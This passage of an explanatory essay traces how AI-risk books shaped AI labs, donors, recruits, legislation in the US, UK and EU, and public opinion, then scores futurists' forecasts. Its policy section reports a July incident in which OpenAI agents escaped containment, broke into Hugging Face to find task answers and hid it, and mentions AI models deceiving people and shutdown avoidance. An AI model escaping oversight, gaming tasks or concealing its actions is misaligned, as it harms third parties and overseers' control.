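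Private emails from before the dispute are better evidence. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes a November 2015 email in which Musk promised Altman as much of his time as would be useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really thought AI might be the greatest near-term danger to humanity's survival, "then action should follow belief". Musk was not writing for a jury, so his fear was probably sincere.

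The evidence that Musk wanted control is also strong, but most of it comes from 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company. A proposed division of shares would have given him 51.2%, and he wanted to appoint four of the first seven board members. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told him they feared he could end up with "unilateral absolute control" over the technology. This evidence is less useful for explaining why he backed a nonprofit two years earlier. Fear of AI and a wish to control it are also compatible, because someone who thinks a machine could end humanity has an unusually good reason to want to control it.

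The founders' emails never mention Bostrom or his book, except perhaps in redacted passages. The Verge's description of the nine exhibits released on 29 April, most of which concern the founding, doesn't mention either. In the first lawsuit, Musk's lawyers named two people who had raised the same fears before him: the physicist Stephen Hawking and Bill Joy, whose essay had drawn on Drexler's grey goo. In the second, Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) named Hawking again but replaced Joy with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had just won a Nobel prize.

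This absence is only weak evidence against the book's influence. The emails are mostly about salaries, computers and board seats, and the founders may have discussed their reading in person. The judge also barred an expert witness for Musk from discussing extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), so lawyers had little chance to bring up a book on that subject. Bostrom had also become awkward to cite after a racist email he wrote in the 1990s surfaced in 2023, as Al-Sibai recounts in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (2025).

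The jury found against Musk because he had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict therefore didn't settle whose account of the founding was right.

### What the founders of DeepMind and Anthropic had read

DeepMind's founders started work four years before *Superintelligence* came out, and the book most clearly linked to them is optimistic. Shane Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he formed his expectations about AI around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil persuaded him that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially for decades. Hassabis more often mentions Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent, superintelligent machines look after people.

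Legg also took the danger seriously, saying in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. So a reader can accept an optimist's timetable and someone else's warning about the danger, and still decide to build AI.

People who warned about AI helped DeepMind raise money. In 2010 Hassabis and Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through a conference run by the Singularity Institute. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was by then the most prominent writer of online essays about the danger of superintelligence. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, also invested. These investments are better evidence that warnings can help a laboratory raise money than anything linked to *Superintelligence*, but the warnings were essays and conversations rather than books.

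Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that Kurzweil's writing helped interest him in AI when he was a student. Another founder, Benjamin Mann, told an interviewer in 2025 that reading *Superintelligence* in about 2016 had made the problem of AI safety real to him. Mann may well have chosen his career differently without the book.

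Amodei's early writing suggests that the book had less effect on him. In 2016 he and Chris Olah, another future founder of Anthropic, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with four colleagues. They cited *Superintelligence* as an example of discussion about extreme scenarios, but argued that researchers could study accidents without invoking them. They preferred examples like a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase.

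The founders of Anthropic mostly knew each other from OpenAI, and they left after disagreeing with its leaders about direction and safety. If the book helped bring about OpenAI, it also indirectly helped bring about Anthropic. But the claim about Anthropic depends on the claim about OpenAI, so it can't be stronger.

### Donors

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the largest funder of work on AI risk. It gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run it, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute's arguments in 2012. By 2016 he had changed his mind and made AI risk one of Open Philanthropy's priorities.

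*Superintelligence* appeared between those dates and could have contributed, as could the Puerto Rico conference, the rapid progress of AI, and years of conversations with people who already believed in the danger. Open Philanthropy's first large step was to add about $1.2 million to the research grants that Musk's gift funded in 2015. In 2016 it gave about $5.5 million to a new centre for AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to matter more than the money, because it wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety.

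It also supported Bostrom's institute, with about £1.6 million in 2017 and about £13 million in 2018. *Superintelligence* had made Bostrom famous by then, which must have helped to attract the money. But the institute had opened in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology writer and entrepreneur, and it employed Bostrom while he wrote the book, so donors had already helped to produce it. Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

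Open Philanthropy also paid to promote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival by Toby Ord, one of Bostrom's colleagues. This complicates any claim that the book steered a decision, because if the promotion led a legislator or student to read it and act, part of the credit belongs to the donor.

### Recruits

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the distant future, including by reducing the risk from AI. It wanted to learn what had brought people into this work. Rose describes the results in *Introduction & Takeaways*. Staff invited people whom they or their advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers, and asked respondents in several ways what had most increased the good they expected to do.

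The questionnaire listed 34 possible influences. Respondents gave organisations 60–70% of the credit, books and other writing 20–30%, and local groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. The works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer were among the few influences that ranked near the top on every measure.

Books and other writing did worse when Rose added conversations with particular people to the comparison. On the one measure that allowed this comparison, organisations got about 40% of the credit, individuals 30% and writing 15%. So, at least by respondents' own accounts, talking to someone already in the field mattered about twice as much as reading.

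The method probably overstates all of these influences. As Rose acknowledges, the survey mostly records success stories. Someone who read *Superintelligence* and was unmoved would not have received an invitation, so the survey can't show what share of readers changed their careers. It also mainly captures influences from 2015 to 2018, when *Superintelligence* was fairly new, and would have missed many people who joined earlier. Respondents may have remembered a famous book more easily than a casual conversation, and some may have wanted to please an organisation that could give them a grant.

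Although "Bostrom's works" also includes his academic papers, the results are decent evidence that *Superintelligence* helped to recruit people, because Bostrom did well compared with organisations that have many staff. We can learn little from them about the founding of laboratories, since most respondents were not founders or rich donors.

### The argument that warnings sped up the race

Some critics think that warnings about AI helped bring about the danger they described, much as enthusiasm for Drexler's ideas may have helped raise money for nanotechnology. The argument has four steps.

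1. Warnings persuaded rich and talented people that superintelligence was possible and might come soon.
2. Those people concluded that someone would build it anyway, so they should do it first.
3. They founded or funded laboratories that would not otherwise have existed.
4. Those laboratories made AI advance faster than it would have without them.

Altman has endorsed much of this. In February 2023 he posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was well placed to know what had influenced OpenAI's founding, and the claim did not obviously flatter him, though he may have been teasing a critic who wanted his company to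 stop.

Warnings persuaded some readers, such as Tallinn and perhaps Altman, that superintelligence was possible. But Kurzweil persuaded Legg of the same thing while promising a wonderful future. A book can therefore encourage people to build AI by making it sound powerful and near, whether or not its author is alarmed.

Engineers also had more direct evidence. In 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky entered a neural network, a program that learns from examples, in a contest to identify objects in photographs, and beat the other entrants by a wide margin. Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012 and bought the three researchers' company in 2013. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, and the Chinese company Baidu hired the prominent researcher Andrew Ng in May 2014. The companies did all this before *Superintelligence* came out, in response to a technology that had started to work.

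**Readers concluded that they should build powerful AI first.** Altman wrote this down in his May 2015 email, which is unusually good evidence for this step. Anthropic similarly justifies its own existence by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

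Bostrom supplied part of the reasoning for racing to build superintelligence. If the first superintelligence can outpace every rival, then coming second is worth very little, and a reader who distrusts the leader has a motive to race. Bostrom recognised this danger and recommended collaboration instead. Most of his readers did not start laboratories, and a warning doesn't determine how even an eager reader will respond. In 2014 Musk feared that humanity was just a biological boot loader for machine intelligence, but he has since changed his view. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now suggests humanity might succeed by spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, although he still worries about safety.

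It is plausible that OpenAI would not have existed without Elon Musk. In November 2015 he insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He gave more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020. His lawyers say it is highly likely that OpenAI would never have started without him. They had an interest in saying so, but his name did help with recruiting.

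OpenAI says that its nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. If the second figure includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million, then Musk and Open Philanthropy, both worried about AI risk, provided more than half of the roughly $135 million total. Funders with this concern were also important to Anthropic. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder later convicted of fraud, led a $580 million round the next year. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk was common.

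Bill Gates also recommended *Superintelligence*, and in October 2015 Altman hoped to have him "locked down" as a donor within a week. But Gates was not among the backers OpenAI announced that December. This single case suggests that the book wasn't enough to make someone fund a laboratory without another motive, such as Musk's rivalry with Google.

**The laboratories sped up AI.** The usual reply is that the money and talent were coming anyway. In 2016 DeepMind alone had operating expenses of about $250 million, according to an email to Musk from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. That is nearly twice what OpenAI's nonprofit raised from all its donors. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's laboratories, had about 100,000 of the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. Google researchers also invented the transformer that year, the design behind ChatGPT and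 most similar systems.

Warnings can't account for the scale of the later funding, most of which came from investors who expected a return. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that there was appetite for donations but a "very large appetite for investments". OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, saying it had been unable to raise enough as a nonprofit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

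The reply is less convincing about how the companies spent their money. Google had built chatbots by 2021 but did not release one to the general public until after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. OpenAI also bet earlier than most of its rivals on training ever larger language models. So OpenAI probably brought forward both the products and the rush of investment that followed. Google and others were close enough behind that these more likely came a year or two early than a decade early.

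If OpenAI brought today's AI forward by two years, and there was a 15% chance that its founding depended on *Superintelligence*, the book's expected contribution is 15% of 24 months, or between three and four months. The two years and the 15% are both guesses. The chance that OpenAI's founding depended on AI warnings of every kind, including Yudkowsky's essays and Hassabis's conversation with Musk in 2012, is much higher. If it was 70%, the expected contribution of those warnings together is about seventeen months. The same warnings also led people to fund most of the early AI safety research, so whether they did more harm than good depends on how valuable that research was.

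## AI risk books, public opinion and legislators

A founder persuaded by a book can start a company, but persuading one member of Congress changes little by itself because legislation needs a majority. The best-documented case is Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, who has promoted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute).

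Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can choose what goals a modern AI system will end up with, because developers train these systems instead of writing them line by line. They expect that a superintelligence would probably have goals that did not require people, would take the resources people live on, and would win any fight over those resources. They propose a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful general-purpose AI.

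### Brad Sherman's bill

Within about four months of the book's publication, Sherman held it up at a congressional hearing and recommended it. He later introduced a bill that names it. In *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, his summary of the bill, Sherman writes that the book's title sums up the risk and that he developed the bill in consultation with Soares. These events show that Sherman cited the book, and it is unusual for an author to have a documented part in drafting a bill.

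The bill would pay for research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. Researchers there would look for ways to detect and prevent "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" and other signs that an AI system is setting its own goals. Sherman describes this as a small box that watches a big box.

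The bill adopts little of the book's remedy and an altered version of its account of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop, while Sherman thinks a pause is unlikely and wants to fund research. He told an audience in June 2026 that, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, a self-aware AI would find humanity "annoying and threatening". In the book, an AI can be dangerous without being self-aware or disliking anyone, because it only has to pursue its goals very well, as a chess program pursues checkmate.

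Sherman also held these views long before the book came out. *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026) quotes his 2005 speech to UCLA graduates, in which he said that engineers were about three decades away from a self-aware computer far more intelligent than people. In 2007 he called engineered intelligence a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He also warned that somebody would help a malevolent computer out of its box in return for a good stock tip, a joke he was still telling in 2026. In 2008 he held hearings on his suggestion that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty could be a model for controlling AI, which resembles the book's call for an international agreement.

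Sherman got a title to quote and an adviser from the book, but it did not change his views. It may have affected when he introduced the bill, although the progress of AI would also explain the timing. Politicians often use research to support positions they already hold, as Carol Weiss told her class, and Sherman seems to have used the book that way.

The consultation may have influenced his wording. On 18 June 2026 Sherman proposed two amendments to a larger bill, both titled *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). In the first, he asked for a non-binding statement that the government should work with AI companies on research like that in his own bill. In the second, he tried to widen a legal definition to cover AI with signs of "self-preservation as an instrumental strategy, or shutdown avoidance". An instrumental strategy is one that helps with some other goal, and the idea is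 central to Bostrom's book and to Yudkowsky's writing. In his speeches, Sherman treats survival more as an instinct that a computer might or might not have. Somebody who knew the field probably suggested the phrase, but any of several advocacy groups could have done so as easily as Soares.

The bill has made little progress. *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists ten AI bills that the House science committee, which oversees the standards institute, passed in June 2026, and Sherman's is not among them. His bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027. Members introduce thousands of bills in each two-year Congress and only a few per cent become law, so influencing a bill's text matters much less than influencing a law.

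### Bills that followed events

Other legislators who proposed controls on powerful AI mostly pointed to things that had just happened.

| Proposal | Date | What its sponsors pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Research and Threat Assessment Act (Sherman) | By June 2026 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and experiments in which AI models deceived people |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | 23 July 2026 | OpenAI's July incident |
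| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Whitesides and Harrigan) | August 2026 | The same incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | 3 September 2026 | The same incident, and AI companies' own admissions |
| Draft safety bill (Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune) | September 2026 | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear threats |

In the July incident, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. They were looking for the answers to their assigned task and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

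Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), an article on Lieu's website, lists five advocacy groups that support the bill but mentions no book.

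Both sponsors of the Kill Switch Act had voiced concern about AI before September 2025. Lieu wrote in *The New York Times* in January 2023 that AI "freaks me out". Moran warned at a hearing in June 2025 that AI systems would soon do their own research and development, a remark that Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* singled out for addressing the central issue. California's legislature had already passed a bill in 2024 that required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, though the governor vetoed it. Yudkowsky and Soares would also doubt that a switch could stop a superintelligence, so the Act is weak evidence that anyone adopted their argument.

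George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan's bill addresses a danger closer to the one in the book. It would have the government monitor how well AI systems can do AI research, an ability that might let them improve themselves. Whitesides's office cites the July incident and the laboratories' growing use of their own systems for research in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

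The proposal that most resembles the book's remedy came from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. According to MeriTalk, their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development until Congress had set safety rules, and create a cabinet-level agency. Sanders also wants the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence everywhere. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes the sponsors' slogan about stopping "AI oligarchs". That is Sanders's usual theme rather than the book's, since Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who owned it.

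The overlap on the ban is hard to interpret because others had already called for one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon among others, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The demand for a pause dates from the institute's open letter of March 2023. Sanders had also told an interviewer in July 2025, two months before the book came out, that knowledgeable people feared losing control of AI. The book may have helped to make a ban respectable, but the bill would look much the same if Sanders had read only the statement. A letter from his staff to Yudkowsky or Soares, or a draft that borrowed their wording, would be better evidence of the book's influence.

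Five days after Sanders introduced the bill, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought AI might wipe out humanity before 2030. Two colleagues backed him, and one, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Common Dreams. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency".

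Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, were already working on a safety bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that the resignation had jolted lawmakers and that this was the only bill with a chance before 2027. Cruz had pushed in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, but he now said publicly that he was working on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", a much narrower danger than the one in the book. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote the same week that "the AI policy window is open, for now", which is close to Kingdon's term. If a window did open, the July incident and an employee's resignation opened it, about a year after the book came out.

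Books could still have affected Congress by influencing the people who gave these warnings. Hubinger used to work at Soares's institute, and one of Anthropic's founders says *Superintelligence* made AI safety real to him. But Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been spreading these ideas in essays and conversations for two decades, so any influence they had on Anthropic's staff came mostly from work that predates the 2025 book.

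### When legislators became alarmed

Sherman's gesture with the book prompted *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a survey published that January in which an AI model searched for statements about AI by every member of Congress. The survey found no substantial quotations from 151 of them, and awareness of human-level AI was "not widespread". By then the book had been out for four months and had been a bestseller.

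By November, Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, had counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. Amram also had an AI model do the first round of grading, and checked the senators more thoroughly than the representatives. The two surveys used different scales, so subtracting one count from the other wouldn't measure the change. Still, if the book had alarmed Congress directly, more of that alarm should have been visible in January.

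Events in 2026 explain the later change better. Congressman Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a gathering where many of the members were worried by Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts at the gathering whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, also attributed the rush of proposals to recent cyber incidents.

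The date of a Senate bill from the previous autumn could misleadingly suggest that the book influenced it. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025, thirteen days after the book was published. The bill would create a federal testing programme to assess "artificial superintelligence, loss of human oversight, or existential threats", and require proposals for government oversight that could include nationalisation, according to Congress Docket. Thirteen days is very little time to write a bill like this, and the two senators had published a plan for licensing powerful AI in September 2023.

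There is a more convincing trace of an older book, *Superintelligence*, in Blumenthal's record. At a hearing in May 2023, he read Sam Altman the warning about superhuman machines from a 2015 blog post in which Altman had recommended the book. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which changed the warning's meaning.

### Britain

Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and posted *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* for his friends. He recommended the book and found its argument for a rapid "intelligence explosion" convincing. Bostrom's point about racing disturbed him most. A careful project might let each machine check the values of a slightly smarter successor, but Hogarth thought the winner of an arms race was unlikely to take such care.

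In April 2023, Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". In June, Rishi Sunak's government made him chair of its new AI taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. His notes show that his exposure came long before he held any power, and the essay contains the same concern about racing.

The government announced the taskforce and its £100 million budget in April, before it hired Hogarth, so the book can't have led to the taskforce through his appointment. His essay might have helped, but it appeared less than two weeks before the announcement. By then ChatGPT had been out for five months and GPT-4 for one, which gave ministers enough reason to want a policy.

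Hogarth had more chance to affect what the taskforce did. The April announcement emphasized building British capability and getting businesses to adopt AI, but under Hogarth the taskforce concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities. Another chair might well have spent the money differently. But by 2023 Hogarth had been investing in AI companies and writing an annual report on the field for years, so *Superintelligence* was one of many influences on him.

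British prime minister Boris Johnson had already quoted another AI risk book, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2021. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who has gained dangerous powers without the wisdom to use them. Johnson repeated the comparison, saying that if a mammal species typically lasts a million years, humanity is about sixteen, and he quoted Ord by name as saying that we are "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". Johnson, or whoever drafted the speech, therefore knew the book's argument.

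However, the speech was about climate change. Johnson wanted countries to promise deeper cuts in emissions before the climate conference in Glasgow that November. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next century at about 1 in 1,000, and from AI at about 1 in 10. Johnson therefore applied the image to a danger that Ord considered a hundred times less likely than AI to cause such a catastrophe. Britain had written its net zero target into law and agreed to host the conference before *The Precipice* was published, so the book did not steer either decision.

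Johnson didn't get his worry about AI from Ord's book either. In his 2019 speech to the General Assembly, six months before the book came out, he wondered whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators" sent to cull the human race. Ord more plausibly influenced Britain's National AI Strategy, published on the same day as the 2021 speech. In it, the government promised to take the long-term risk of misaligned general AI seriously. Ord and other Oxford and Cambridge researchers had been advising officials on extreme risks, and their advice is a more likely source of the promise than his book, though the book may have helped him get a hearing.

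### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had almost nothing in common with the AI risk books. It treated AI as a product and set stricter rules for uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind of system most likely to lead to superintelligence. Legislators added such rules after ChatGPT came out.

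The final Act of 2024 does include some of the books' concerns. Its preamble refers to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", and to the risk that models might copy themselves or train other models. But the wording about copying and training closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023, and the preamble itself attributes the concern about control to "international approaches". The legislators therefore had an official document to work from and did not need to rely on a book.

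*Superintelligence* may also have influenced the Act indirectly, through advocacy groups. The Future of Life Institute lobbied from 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. Musk had funded the institute's first research grants a few months after he recommended *Superintelligence*, and its president, Max Tegmark, had written a popular book, *Life 3.0* (2017). By 2021, though, most of the institute's money came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. The case that *Superintelligence* affected the Act depends on several separate links, none well established, so the chance that all hold is small.

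### What the public already thought

Most of the shift in American opinion that pollsters recorded came before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published in September 2025, which makes it less likely that the book affected Congress through voters.

| Date | What pollsters measured | Share of American respondents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% |
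| August 2023 | The same | 52% |
| August 2024 | The same | 51% |
| June 2025 | The same | 50% |
| September 2023 | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% |
| Autumn 2025 | No superintelligence until it is proven safe, or ever | 64% |

In the Pew Research Center's polling, the big rise in concern came in the first months after ChatGPT's release. The polls on superintelligence were commissioned by two advocacy groups that favour strict regulation, the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and worded their questions differently, so their near-identical figures are less impressive than they look. But the figures resemble those from polls on the nuclear freeze, which barely moved after Schell's book.

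The Future of Life Institute's poll began only about two weeks after the book appeared, so it can't rule out a slower effect. A rise in concern during 2026 would be hard to attribute to the book, because millions more people heard about the July incident and Coxon's resignation than read it. By December 2026, Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, started from public demand for action and argued that Congress should act instead of the states.

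Arguments about extinction can change what people say they worry about. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI as a possible catastrophe, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, and no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. Overall, participants still worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

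Those answers came straight after the reading, though, and the effect may fade as quickly as the worry that *The Day After* caused. Longer exposure to the arguments does not necessarily persuade people either. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spend eight weeks reading and discussing each other's reasons. At the end, the typical worried participant still gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the typical sceptic 0.12%. Most of the participants had thought about the subject before, so a newcomer might be easier to persuade. If so, a book like Yudkowsky and Soares's would be more likely to persuade people without an opinion than opponents.

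### Sceptical books

The same test applies to books that doubt superintelligence. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that companies sell AI that doesn't work, especially software marketed as able to predict who will commit a crime or do well in a job. The day after the book was published, the Federal Trade Commission announced a crackdown on five companies for deceptive claims about AI or schemes built around it. The timing is even closer than for the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, but it isn't evidence of influence either, because investigations take months and the commission had already warned companies in February 2023 about exaggerating what their AI could do.

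Narayanan gave a widely shared talk on AI snake oil in 2019, so his ideas could have reached regulators before *AI Snake Oil* came out. He may have influenced them that way, but the book could not have influenced decisions they had already made. The European Union had agreed to ban some kinds of crime prediction several months before the book was published.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (May 2025) portrays OpenAI as a colonial power that takes other people's data, labour, land and water. Its argument fits the campaign against data centres, which both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon oppose, a broader alliance than any AI risk book has produced. But that campaign was affecting decisions before the book came out. By March 2025, two months before publication, local opposition had blocked or delayed about $64 billion worth of American projects, according to the research group Data Center Watch.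 Residents mostly objected to noise, electricity bills and water use, which they could learn about from planning notices without reading the book.

An error in Hao's book offers an unusually good way to look for the book's influence. The book greatly overstated how much water a proposed Google data centre in Chile would use compared with the local population, because of a mistake over units. Hao corrected the figure after a critic pointed it out. A council or legislator who repeated the original comparison would almost certainly have got it from the book, directly or through someone who had read it.

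## Scoring the forecasts in AI risk books

AI risk books are harder to score than Ehrlich's famine forecasts, because their largest claims have no date and the most serious could come true only once. It helps to begin with the base rate, which is how often similar forecasts have come true. Being right half the time about inventions fifty years away would be a very good record, even though it would be a poor one for tomorrow's weather.

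### How often forecasters are right

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasts, which took almost twenty years. He asked 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism to predict events, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. They made about 28,000 predictions, according to Cato Unbound. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* gives the total as 82,361, probably because it counts the probability of each possible outcome separately. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. According to the review, about 15% of the events the experts had given little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they had considered certain did not.

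The study is often summarised as showing that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, an overstatement that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain about in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Collins adds in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts were bad, but other people were worse. The comparison becomes fairer as forecasts look further ahead. In a class recorded by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that hardly anyone does appreciably better than the chimpanzee at five years.

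Experts can sometimes forecast further ahead than that. Tetlock and colleagues scored 25-year forecasts from 1988 and 1997 and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, though not at predicting which borders would move. The samples were small, and the researchers had deliberately picked things that change slowly, unlike AI. They also suspected that experts exaggerate dangers that make their own subject look important, and people who write alarm books have the same incentive.

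A common way to grade a probability is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% always gets 0.25. The score penalizes false certainty. Suppose an expert calls 100 events impossible and 15 of them happen, roughly as in Tetlock's study. The expert's average score is 0.15, but giving each event a 15% chance would have lowered it to about 0.13.

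Few popular authors state probabilities, so most people who audit books count hits and misses. In 2022 Arb Research, a small consultancy, scored forecasts by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It used only their nonfiction and could find about a third of it in digital form. The table covers forecasts made at least thirty years ahead, except those Arb found ambiguous.

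| Author | Right | Wrong | Share right | Share right among difficult forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky concludes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that the three were mediocre but not clueless. He had a stake in the result, because he commissioned the study to answer people who thought long-range forecasting was hopeless, and he wanted to defend his own view that AI could make this the most important century in history. The scores are also less reliable than they look. Most of the forecasts had no date, so Arb gave them the author's average time horizon, and it judged their difficulty decades later. Heinlein forecast that a giant electronic brain would control every aircraft on a continent. Arb first marked this as correct, then agreed to call it ambiguous after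 a reader objected.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy score varies widely depending on who does the scoring. Kurzweil has claimed to be right about 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to judge 172 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009. One group rated them true or weakly true 42% of the time, and another group 30%. In a follow-up, 105 of his statements about 2019 did worse, with judges rating them flatly false about half the time. The programmer Dan Luu checked a list that Kurzweil's admirers often cite and scored him at 7%.

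Some of this spread comes from vague wording, the complaint in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Some comes from how scorers divide a paragraph into separate predictions. If an invention fails and four other claims depended on it, an admirer may count one miss and a critic five. Luu also found an error that would count under any scoring rule. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years, but the American figure was then about 0.2 years.

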